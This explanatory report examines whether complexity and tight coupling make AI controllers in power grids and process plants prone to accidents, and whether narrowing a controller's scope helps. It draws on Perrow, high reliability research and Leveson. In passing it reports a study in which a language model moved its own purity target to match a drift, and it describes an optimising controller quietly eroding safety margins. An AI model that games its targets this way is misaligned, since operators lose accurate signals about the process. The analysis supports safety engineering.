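# AI controllers in critical infrastructure: how complexity and tight coupling cause failures, and whether narrowing a controller's scope prevents them

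## How infrastructure is controlled, and what complexity and coupling mean

An AI controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical process, such as a distillation column or a section of power grid, and uses a model learned from data to choose the actions it takes to keep the process where it should be. Most controllers in power grids, transport systems and industrial plants are an older kind that follows formulas or rules engineers wrote. A few plants now let controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error that usually starts in a simulator, run some of their equipment.

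In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a major accident, however careful the staff are. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and the process leaves no time to recover, so small failures sooner or later combine into a large one. Giving an AI controller a narrow job is an obvious precaution, but whether it helps depends on what the controller connects to and on what "narrow" means.

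### The control loop and the layers above it

For example, the water level in a tank that supplies a factory might need to stay at 2 metres, a target engineers call the setpoint. A sensor measures the level. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and sends a command to a motorised valve on the inlet pipe. The valve changes the flow, which changes the level. The sensor then measures the new level and the loop repeats, often several times a second.

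The commonest rule for the controller's part is proportional-integral control:

u(t) = u₀ + Kₚ · e(t) + Kᵢ · ∫ e(τ) dτ

Here u is how far the valve is open, u₀ is its usual position, e is the error (setpoint minus measured level), and an engineer tunes the two constants K. If Kₚ is 50 percentage points per metre, a level 0.2 metres too low opens the valve by a further 10 percentage points. The integral term adds up past errors. If the factory starts drawing more water than usual and the level sits slightly low, that term keeps opening the valve until the level returns to the setpoint.

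This loop can go wrong even when every part works. If the sensor's readings arrive late, the controller keeps adding water after the tank has enough, then cuts back too far, and the level swings up and down. But an engineer can read the controller's rule and calculate its response to any sequence of readings. A learned controller uses the same sensor and valve but replaces the formula with a fitted function, often one that takes many measurements at once.

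A grid or a large plant contains thousands of loops, in layers that work at different speeds. On a power grid, the fastest layer is protection relays, devices that disconnect a line or machine when a measurement crosses a limit. A relay can detect a short circuit and trip a circuit breaker within about a tenth of a second. Governors on individual generators respond to a change in grid frequency over seconds. Above them, a central program called automatic generation control adjusts selected power stations every few seconds to bring the frequency back to 50 or 60 hertz. Dispatch, which sets how much each station should produce, is updated every five minutes in many markets, and operators decide hours or a day ahead which stations to have running. A chemical plant is layered similarly, with emergency trips at the fast end, valve loops above them, and production planning at the slow end.

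The layers connect largely through setpoints, the target values that one layer gives the next. Dispatch gives a power station a target output, and the control loops inside the station hold it there. A wrong target therefore reaches the equipment even when every loop is working correctly. People can intervene only where a layer acts slowly enough. An operator has time to question a dispatch target, but not to stop a relay from tripping its breaker.

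### Where AI acts and where it only advises

Engineers often draw these layers as the Purdue model, which numbers them from field equipment at level 0 to business offices at levels 4 and 5. The levels reflect distance from the equipment more than speed. The table below condenses one from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners from six other countries. The last column is an inference from the agencies' descriptions.

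| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists | Does the AI act on equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | No |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process or line | Lightweight pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing load, maintaining a known safe state | It can |
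| 2: local supervision | Control-room software and operator screens for one process | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators | No, it advises |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, archives of past measurements | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators | No, it advises |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of plant and IT data for threats | Not on plant equipment, typically |

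Only the models in the level 1 row are placed where they could move equipment, and they are small models pre-trained for a fixed job. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically appear at levels 4 and 5, and the agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. They also distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. They advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

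CISA's table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it is a poor guide to which are in operation. Finding that out requires checking each industry separately.

The clearest cases of AI in direct control come from process plants and from one supplier, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa. Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber ingredients, jointly announced that ENEOS had agreed to officially adopt Yokogawa's reinforcement learning controller after the controller had run a distillation column for almost a year. Yokogawa (2025) reported that several coordinated agents using the same algorithm were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Acid gas removal strips corrosive gases such as hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas.

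The Fadhili engineers introduced the agents in three phases. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the engineers trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, checked their reliability, and then connected them to the existing control system in a way that kept its safety functions. Cook (2025) reports that the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the unwanted gases) and about 5% less electricity as a result. These figures don't measure how often the agents did something unexpected, and a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

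AI also controls equipment that consumes power. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes two applications that have come into use recently. One adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and the other moves electricity use to cheaper hours, for instance by waiting until evening to start a washing machine. Both change the demand that the grid has to meet.

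On the grid itself, the industry is more cautious. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025; T&D stands for transmission and distribution), Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory sort the uses of AI in US electric utilities into detection, prediction, optimisation and control, and business tasks. They conclude that utilities still approach fully autonomous optimisation carefully, for safety reasons. Their main counterexample is Entergy Louisiana, a utility that uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages, but the description covers both crews replacing transformers before they fail and the system rerouting power by itself, and the total does not show how many outages each prevented. Stewart and colleagues also list a commercial category of autonomous grid control, in which AI adjusts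 protection settings in real time. Their example is a Google-linked product, but the fact that it is on the market is weak evidence that any utility has let it change those settings.

Grid operators' own documents also describe machine learning mostly as a tool for forecasting and for informing staff. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, described its tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Two tools in use forecast how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. A third, still in development, looks for errors in market prices. The paper mentions reinforcement learning for frequency and voltage control only in a survey of possible uses across the industry. Stewart and colleagues report that California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that reads outage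 reports and briefs the staff who decide how to respond. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an association of power-system engineers, draws partly on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries. CIGRE's working group selected five uses, including renewable forecasting and alarm management, and fitted all five into a human operator's workflow. The survey dates from late 2022 and early 2023, so by itself it is weak evidence of current practice.

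The 2026 projects have not broken the pattern:

- Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon are testing AI tools in a laboratory control centre to help operators through storms and attacks, with the stated aim of supporting human oversight, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.
- The US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects in July. Among the grid work that POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes are models that could cut the studies needed to connect a data centre from months or years to minutes.
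- ERCOT and MIT are also working on machine learning for connection planning, as Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reported in December.

So AI acts directly on some process units and on some electricity demand, while in the control rooms of large grids it mostly forecasts and advises. This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and CISA tells owners to demand explicit details from vendors, which suggests that owners do not always have them. Second, the difference between forecasting and acting can be small. When ERCOT investigated anomalies in its market prices, it traced most of them to faulty inputs to the program that sets generator outputs and prices, and some errors could stay hidden for more than six months. ERCOT does not blame machine learning for those inputs, but a learned forecast fed into such a program without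 review would affect the generators in the same way.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory began with one accident. On 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor's coolant, so the plant had backup pumps. These started, but two valves that should have been open were shut and blocked their water. Pressure in the reactor's coolant circuit rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically.

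The relief valve should have closed again about 13 seconds after the start, but it stuck open. A lamp on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The lamp showed only whether the valve had a signal to open, so the panel displayed the controller's command where the operators expected a sensor's reading. Steam was also pushing water up into the part of the circuit where another instrument sat. Its reading suggested that the circuit held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

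Each of these faults was minor, and the plant could have survived any of them alone. Together they produced a situation that the operators could not understand as it happened. Perrow drew on this to distinguish component failure accidents from system accidents. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence that designers had anticipated. For example, a pump seizes, the flow stops, and the tank behind it overflows. A system accident comes from several failures interacting in a way that nobody had anticipated.

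A component failure accident can be as severe as a system accident. A dam wall that gives way may kill thousands of people, but it still counts as a component failure accident because everyone knows what follows when a dam wall gives way. The two kinds of accident need different remedies. A stronger wall or a better pump deals with the failure of that part, but after a system accident an engineer can repair every part involved and still have little protection against the next combination of failures. Perrow also called system accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is put together, even if they happen decades apart.

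### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow argued that two properties make system accidents likely. The first is interactive complexity. Interactions are linear when they follow the expected sequence of production, or when they are unplanned but easy to see. They are complex when the sequence is unfamiliar or unplanned and people either cannot see it or cannot immediately understand it. According to Perrow, a design produces complex interactions when parts sit close together, so that a leak from one damages its neighbour; when a single component does two jobs, so that its failure upsets two processes; and when operators have to infer the state of the process from indirect signs, as they did from the lamp at Three Mile Island. A system can have very many parts and still be linear, as a long assembly line is.

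The second property is tight coupling, a lack of slack between one event and the next. In a tightly coupled process, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, only one method works, and there is little spare stock, equipment or staff. Suppose the water tank's inlet valve sticks open and the tank gains 10 litres per second. If the tank has a floor area of 6 square metres and 1 metre of spare height, it can take another 6,000 litres, so the staff have ten minutes before it overflows. With the same valve, sensor and controller but a floor area of 0.6 square metres, they have one minute.

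Perrow treated the two properties as independent, which gives four combinations:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

Engineers understand how dams fail, but nobody can stop the water once the wall gives way. On an assembly line, a stoppage is easy to see and half-finished goods can wait. In a university, teaching, research, funding and staffing affect one another in ways that surprise even the people in charge, but they usually have a term or a year to sort out problems. Parts of a nuclear plant can also affect one another in unexpected ways, and operators have little time to respond.

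Perrow was pessimistic about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled because he thought no organisation could meet their conflicting demands well. The people nearest the trouble need freedom to investigate and improvise when interactions are complex, because no manual covers what they are seeing. But tight coupling requires them to carry out prescribed steps at once and in order, because a delay or a local experiment can make things worse. Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

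He classed chemical plants with nuclear plants as complex and tightly coupled, and power grids with dams as linear and tightly coupled. If he was right, the process plants where AI already controls equipment belong to the more accident-prone type. He based these classifications on his own judgement rather than measurement, which critics have emphasized, and they are more than forty years old. His vocabulary is still in use, however. CISA gives complexity its own entry in its list of AI risks and, under reliability, names "tighter coupling of actions" as a source of cascading failures, in which each failure makes the next more likely.

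### Four dimensions of scope

A controller's scope is what it may do, and it has four dimensions: the task, the actions available, the conditions in which it may work, and its authority, meaning whether it acts or only advises. The ENEOS column shows that these dimensions can vary separately. It separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons. The process runs continuously, and Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account sponsored by Yokogawa, explains that changes in temperature, heat supply or the composition of the incoming mixture can affect purity and energy use. The controller operates two valves, and the project's goal was to maximise both product quality and energy savings, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

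An engineer could narrow that scope in four separate ways. The limits below are illustrations and do not describe how ENEOS configured the column.

- The task could shrink from quality and energy together to holding a single temperature at its setpoint. The controller would still have the full range of both valves, in any weather, with nobody approving its moves.
- The actions could shrink while the ambitious goal stayed. Each valve might have to remain between 30% and 60% open and move by no more than two percentage points a minute.
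- The conditions could shrink to mixtures and outdoor temperatures that the engineers had tested, with start-up after a maintenance shutdown excluded. Engineers call such a stated set of conditions an operating domain. Inside it the controller would pursue both goals and move both valves freely.
- The authority could shrink to advice. The model would calculate positions for both valves in all conditions, and an operator would decide whether to enter them.

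A model's authority can range from forecasting, to recommending an action, to acting after approval, to acting alone and notifying the operator afterwards. CISA also considers AI that updates the control logic itself, which gives it more authority than moving a valve does because it changes how other controllers will behave later.

The term "narrow AI" covers only the first dimension. ERCOT defines it as AI designed for specific tasks, and a controller can meet that definition while being dangerously unrestricted in the other three. For example, a learned controller whose only task is to hold the water tank's level can empty the tank after one bad sensor reading if it has unrestricted use of a drain valve. By contrast, ERCOT's battery forecaster covers every battery on the Texas grid but has no authority to charge or discharge any of them.

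## How well complexity and coupling predict accidents

If Perrow is right, engineers can make unanticipated accidents less common by reducing complexity and coupling, and narrowing an AI controller's scope may be one way to reduce both. Few people have tested his theory against data. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco (2005) found only one earlier attempt to measure the two properties, in a study of oil refineries.

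### Why the theory is hard to test

Perrow restated his position around 2001 in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. He wrote that system accidents are inevitable in complex and tightly coupled systems but rare, and that component failure accidents are far more common. Surprises are to be expected partly because components can combine in so many ways. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains that a standard risk analysis examines how each component could fail on its own. A plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs of components and about 166 million groups of three. Even if nearly all of these combinations are harmless, nobody can check them all to find the few that are not.

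An "inevitable" accident may still take decades to happen, though. Suppose a plant has a constant chance p of a system accident each year. The chance that it runs for T years without one is (1 − p)^T. If p is 1 in 1,000, the plant has a 96% chance of going forty years without a system accident. If p is 1 in 100, the chance is still 67%, although the plant is ten times as dangerous. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* makes the general point that no past record without a normal accident rules out a future one. Pooling records from many plants would make the two rates easier to tell apart, since 500 such plants would have about 20 accidents over forty years at the lower rate and 200 at the higher.

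Counting normal accidents requires agreement on which accidents qualify, and Perrow defines them narrowly. He excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because in each case designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Other cases are ambiguous, such as the train collision at Åsta, Norway, in 2000, which SINTEF examined. It resembled a 1975 collision and several people had warned of a repeat, which suggests a component failure accident. But the control centre had no effective way to reach the train crews, so a tightly coupled system lacked the central control that Perrow thinks it needs.

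Perrow admitted that he might have placed industries on his chart of complexity and coupling partly "from a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents". If he did, the chart cannot count as a prediction of those accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes this admission and adds that the chart fits the accident record badly. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the corner for complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining is low on the chart but has historically been very dangerous.

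Some of this criticism does not apply to Perrow's theory. Leveson and colleagues also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous kinds of manufacturing. Perrow rated manufacturing low in complexity and coupling, but he rated chemical plants complex and tightly coupled. Mining deaths are evidence against his theory only if they result from system accidents, and he considers most mining accidents to be preventable component failures.

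A more damaging objection is that designs differ within an industry. Perrow himself mentions that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones. A fair test would rate individual plants by their design. It would also compare plants with similar hazards, because a teddy bear factory can't release a toxic cloud however complex it is.

### Measurements in refineries and on a simulator

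Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) compared the complexity and coupling of refineries with their accident records. By Sammarco's account, Wolf modelled a refinery as process units, the pipes that link them, and nodes, the points where pipes connect and where staff monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index representing the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. The number of possible states grows quickly as parts are added. Ten valves that can each be open or shut have 1,024 combined positions, and twenty have more than a million. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions.

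Wolf studied coupling in a second paper, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002). He compared 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between a refinery's resources and how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. He concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If so, two refineries with identical equipment could differ in coupling because one has fewer spare staff.

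Perrow welcomed the refinery research and wrote that it "supports and even extends" his theory. But there are at least three reasons for caution:

- An index built from units, pipes and nodes tends to rise with the size of the plant, and a bigger plant has more seals that can leak. If releases come from single failures, doubling the number of components roughly doubles them. If they come from pairs of failures, doubling the components could quadruple them. Only the faster growth would be a sign of interactions, and a finding of "more releases" is compatible with either.
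- Complex refineries may be accident-prone because they are old. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins on a study of US refineries in which "the largest and most complex refineries in the sample are also the oldest".
- Many releases and fires are probably component failure accidents, which Perrow's theory does not set out to explain.

Wolf's results are decent evidence that refineries have more accidents when they are complex or short of resources, but weak evidence that unanticipated interactions cause the difference.

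Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, wanted a measure that designers could apply before building a system. He drew a system's requirements as a graph in which each variable is a node and an arrow shows that one variable depends on another. He then tried 15 metrics that count features of the graph. One is the number of independent paths through it. Four variables in a simple chain have one such path, while the same four with extra cross-links can have five. Another is the number of arrows leaving a variable, which shows how many others it can disturb directly.

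He tested them on a more complex and a simpler version of a simulated controller for office lighting. Thirty-two volunteers from the institute used both versions in three scenarios, half in one order and half in another, and rated the system from 1 to 5. Observers who did not know the purpose of the research took notes, which also counted towards the scores. Sammarco discarded four volunteers' data because their almost uniformly high ratings contradicted the notes.

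The volunteers found the simpler version much more predictable. Its median predictability scores in the three scenarios ranged from 4.38 to 4.95, compared with 2.42 to 2.64 for the complex version. Usability differed less, with medians of 4.25 and 4.04 in one scenario. Five of the 15 metrics passed Sammarco's threshold, a correlation of 0.25 with the overall pattern of ratings. A count of independent paths had the strongest correlation, at 0.54.

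This experiment measured confusion, not accidents. Confusion can contribute to accidents, as it did at Three Mile Island, but an office lighting system is very different from a reactor. The metrics covered only interactions, so the experiment did not test coupling. It also had only six cases, three scenarios in two versions each, which is too few to identify which feature confused people. Sammarco cautions that the metric values alone cannot be used to predict outcomes.

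### High reliability organisations

Perrow tried to explain why such systems fail, but some of them rarely do. To find out why, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the management of a power grid, which they called high reliability organisations. SINTEF repeats figures that La Porte and Paula Consolini gave for carriers in 1991. A six-month deployment typically includes more than 10,000 landings without an accident. The crew moves aircraft around the deck over 600 times a day, and two aircraft touch about once in 7,000 moves, or roughly every twelve days.

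The researchers credited the way the crews were organised. Crew members have overlapping skills and can see one another work, so someone usually catches a mistake before it matters. Senior members make the decisions in quiet periods, but when demand peaks, whoever knows most about the problem takes charge. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, argued that a shared culture, passed on partly through stories, can make people act consistently without detailed orders. If he is right, an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once, and Perrow's main reason for pessimism no longer holds.

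The political scientist Scott Sagan, who sides with Perrow, used both theories to examine accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found high reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and organisations often failed to learn from accidents and put their own interests ahead of safety. Yet no weapon detonated, and Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can take Sagan's near misses as evidence of either luck or strong defences. They see no systematic way to decide between the two.

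Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the Berkeley group studied the right systems. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the handoffs between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is nearly the opposite of interactive complexity. Perrow had classed power grids as linear, so they are not a counterexample to his theory either.

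The researchers also picked organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common, which cannot show that the shared practices caused those records. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, dispute the good record of carrier landings, describing the accident rate as relatively high for a high-risk activity. They conclude that the safety of loosely coupled systems supports Perrow's theory more than it contradicts it.

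### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely. She and her co-authors reject his claim that they make accidents inevitable, which they call "overly pessimistic". They say the only engineering remedy Perrow considers is redundancy, which can add complexity. Engineers have better options, such as replacing a hazardous material, removing unnecessary connections or fitting interlocks that block a dangerous combination of actions. They also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident to protect against it. A ship, for example, can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink.

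Like Leveson and her colleagues, *Accidents, Normal* recommends simpler and more loosely coupled designs, and Perrow notes that most systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have since become less so. The two sides still disagree, mainly about who will pay. Many interactions exist because they save money. A chemical plant, for instance, uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, and separating the stages means buying more energy. Perrow doubted that the people who profit from risky systems would accept such costs, whereas Leveson and her colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off that engineers can inform but not settle.

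Leveson disagrees further with Perrow about accidents in which no component fails. According to the accepted explanation of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999, lowering the spacecraft's legs during descent produced a spurious signal. Engineers expected such noise, but the software's designers understood this signal to mean touchdown, so the software shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. In this account, the legs, engines and software all worked as specified. Perrow defines a system accident as several failures interacting, so this one does not clearly fit his theory.

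Leveson's alternative, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. It has three main concepts:

- A safety constraint is a condition that the system must always meet. The lander's engines, for example, had to stay on until it reached the surface.
- The control structure is the hierarchy that enforces the constraints, from automatic controllers up through operators and managers to regulators, with information flowing back up.
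- A process model is a controller's picture of what it controls, whether that picture is in software or in an operator's head. Accidents often happen when the picture no longer matches reality, or when two controllers each assume that the other is acting.

Dulac and colleagues analyze the contamination of drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven in 2000. The province had closed a government laboratory that tested water. The private laboratories that took over were not required to report contamination to the relevant ministries, so officials continued to overestimate the water's quality. An analysis of only the pumps and valves would have missed this gap in reporting.

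Dulac and colleagues also list uses of the method in the Space Shuttle programme, the pharmaceutical industry and outpatient surgery. These examples show that analysts can apply the method, but they don't include a comparison of accident rates with and without it. Almost any accident looks like inadequate control in hindsight, so STAMP, as a general theory of accidents, may be as hard to refute as Perrow's.

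### Whether time reconciles the theories

Samir Shrivastava and colleagues tried to end the dispute between Perrow and the high reliability researchers in 2009. They argued that the two theories seem to conflict because they describe accidents at different points in time. In their account, high reliability theory covers the period, which may last months or years, when alert staff can catch small faults. Perrow's theory describes what happens once several faults have combined and the process is moving faster than anyone can follow.

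According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to Perrow, he rejected the idea that complexity and coupling depend on the time of operation, and maintained that normal accidents will happen whether or not an organisation follows high reliability practices.

A gas blowout on the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A in 2004 suggests that a system's complexity and coupling change over time more than Perrow allowed. SINTEF reports that the planners had not considered the well operation particularly complex. Once gas was rising through the sea, the crew needed more drilling mud to control the well, but a supply ship bringing it might have ignited the gas. The crew had shut down the main power supply for the same reason, but needed it to pump mud into the well. Perrow could answer that these connections had existed all along, but anyone who rated the platform's complexity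 and coupling on an ordinary day would have rated them too low.

*Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) suggests that an organisation can become highly reliable over time if it reports and learns from the small incidents that a complex system keeps producing. Such learning should work best for failures that recur. It may also help a little with new combinations of failures, because three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before.

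### What this implies for narrowing a controller

On Perrow's account, a restriction helps to the extent that it removes interactions. Taking the drain valve away from the water tank's AI controller removes one. Giving the controller a simpler goal but leaving it in charge of both valves does much less to reduce interactions. Isolation should help too. Perrow found some reassurance in the start of the year 2000, when the date change caused many computer systems to fail but the failures did not combine into something larger. However, extensive repairs beforehand made the date change an easier test of whether failures would combine.

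High reliability theory focuses on the people around the controller, who would need to know its behaviour very well, treat small oddities as warnings and have the authority to switch it off without asking. A narrow scope makes this more achievable because there is less to learn. But the organisations that the Berkeley group admired had used much the same technology for decades. If a supplier retrains the model every month, the staff's knowledge may be out of date before it becomes useful.

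Leveson's approach starts from the whole plant. Engineers would write down the constraints, such as that the tank must not overflow and the factory's boilers must not run dry, and then derive the controller's limits from them. A seemingly cautious rule that keeps the inlet valve between 30% and 60% open would leave the boilers short of water on a day when they need it 80% open. The controller would also need to detect when an operator has switched the valve to manual. Otherwise, the integral term in its formula will keep adding up an error that the controller cannot correct.

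## How a learned controller changes complexity and coupling

If narrowing a controller helps by removing interactions, it matters which interactions a learned controller adds. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that treating a large model as a single component only seems to reduce interactions, because many components, inputs and human judgements are now inside it. For example, a plant diagram can look simpler when one box marked "AI" replaces several valve loops and the operator who balanced them.

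*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) gives an example from translation software. Older programs worked in stages, and a check after each stage could stop an error from reaching the next. Newer ones do the whole job in one neural network, which has no intermediate results to check.

The equipment around the model adds interactions too. CISA and other agencies warn that AI usually makes the overall system more complex, which makes faults harder to trace. A model may need new data connections to old equipment that lacks standard data formats, and perhaps a link to a cloud service. If staff cannot tell why the model acted, recovery takes longer. This is the agencies' judgement and not a measurement, but it leads them to advise owners to consider first whether an established tool would do the job.

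### Drift and bursting

Adaptive controllers, which re-estimate their own settings while they run, are an early example of learning controllers that surprised their designers. Engineers began developing them in the 1950s, largely for aircraft autopilots. Some worked well for a long time, began to oscillate widely, and then settled down again without repair. Engineers call this bursting. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) includes it among the failures that researchers had to explain before people could trust the technology.

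The water tank shows how it can happen. Suppose that every minute the controller corrects the error in the level by a factor K:

next error = (1 − K) × present error

If K is 0.5, the error halves every minute. If K is 1.9, the controller overshoots, and 90% of the error reappears on the other side of the setpoint. At 2 the level swings forever, and at 2.1 the swings grow by 10% a minute. But while the level is exactly at the setpoint, the controller does nothing, whichever of these values K has. A controller that estimates K from its own measurements therefore gets almost no useful information during a week when the level barely moves, and sensor noise can push its estimate from 0.5 towards 2 without any visible effect. When the factory suddenly draws more water, the level starts to swing. The swings give the controller enough information to correct its estimate, and the level settles again.

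*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) works through a fuller version of this example, with two unknown parameters. Bursting occurs only when there are disturbances and the measurements vary too little to identify the parameters. Engineers can prevent it by deliberately varying the setpoint or by keeping the estimates within fixed bounds. Without such measures, a month of smooth running is poor evidence of safety, because the estimates drift while the system is running smoothly.

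A controller cannot burst in this way if engineers freeze its model before installing it. The ENEOS controller seems to have a frozen model, since Yokogawa describes training it on a simulator and then introducing a new version after a maintenance shutdown. Annaswamy and Fradkov nevertheless consider neural-network controllers "highly prone" to bursting when the plant changes in ways that training did not cover. Their argument is theoretical and applies most clearly to networks that keep learning. In 2021 they called the lack of guarantees for such cases an open problem.

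### Conditions missing from the training data

A frozen model gradually becomes less accurate as pipes foul, suppliers change and managers alter the production process. CISA calls this model drift. The model may also respond badly to a combination of readings that its training data did not contain.

Testing with random disturbances may not find a learned controller's dangerous responses. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent with disturbances chosen to make it fail. This training exposed failures that random disturbances would have been extremely unlikely to produce. A controller could therefore pass thousands of noisy simulations and still respond dangerously to a rare combination of disturbances.

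Learned controllers sometimes perform badly partly because they receive inaccurate information. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) tested a learned grid controller, without further training, in a simulation where electricity demand became more variable than it had been in training. It compared versions of the controller that received uncorrected estimates of demand, estimates corrected with measurements, or the true values. As demand became more variable, the corrected version's lead over the uncorrected one grew from about 90 points to 206 on the experiment's performance score. The gap between the corrected version and the one with true values barely changed, at just over 50 points. Much of the policy's apparent failure in unfamiliar conditions therefore came from bad estimates.

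Language models can also fail by changing a target to match an error. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, put a language model in charge of a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes the model set purity targets for the top and bottom products, and conventional controllers moved the valves. At one operating point, when the flow into the column rose by 20%, the bottom product drifted off specification. In six of ten runs, the model changed its target to follow the drift.

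Rosenthal also tested a safety check that simulated the next 30 minutes before accepting a target. It passed the first bad targets because the danger came from the sequence, and none of them would have broken a limit in that time. Rosenthal traced the behaviour to an instruction to minimise error that left unclear what the error was measured from. Adding one line to the instructions reduced the failures from six in ten to none. The fix was easy once somebody had seen the problem, but it offers little protection against other misunderstandings.

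Unfamiliar behaviour can also be correct. ENEOS staff told Yokogawa that the controller sometimes moves the valves in ways that "humans would never think of". During its first 35 days in control, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop it. According to Control Global, nobody had to take over and no product was off specification, so the moves were apparently correct. But the operators could not tell this at the time, and they might have had the same trouble recognising a real fault.

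*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the main advantage of reinforcement learning is that it can find cheap actions that dispatchers do not know about or are not used to. One such action is to redirect power by changing how parts of the grid connect, which has no operating cost. This could relieve an overloaded line but also leave the dispatcher with a network layout they have never seen.

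### Less margin and less time

A controller can tighten coupling without any change to the equipment. Suppose the tank overflows at 3 metres. Operators who let the level vary by half a metre keep the setpoint at 2 metres, so if the inlet valve sticks open, they have ten minutes before the tank overflows. With a learned controller that holds the level to within 10 centimetres, the owner can keep that setpoint or raise it to 2.8 metres to give the factory more water in reserve. At the higher setpoint, a stuck valve would leave only two minutes. A controller whose goal is to maximise stored water would choose the higher level by itself unless somebody limited it, and its daily records would show excellent performance.

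Rosenthal's experiment shows how a process behaves with no margin, although here a person had removed it. The specification for the top product was 99% purity, and the safety check's upper limit was also 99%. Ordinary corrections after a disturbance left the purity above the limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which accounted for 534 of the check's 590 interventions. In 221 of the 590, the check blocked the specification and then restored it. At one operating point, the check rejected the first target in all 50 runs and ended each run immediately, even though the language model had proposed the correct target.

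Any controller would have had this problem, but it matters more for one that optimises, because a plant is often most profitable when run close to a limit. Better use of waste heat could explain the 40% cut in steam at ENEOS, so the cut is not evidence that the column lost margin.

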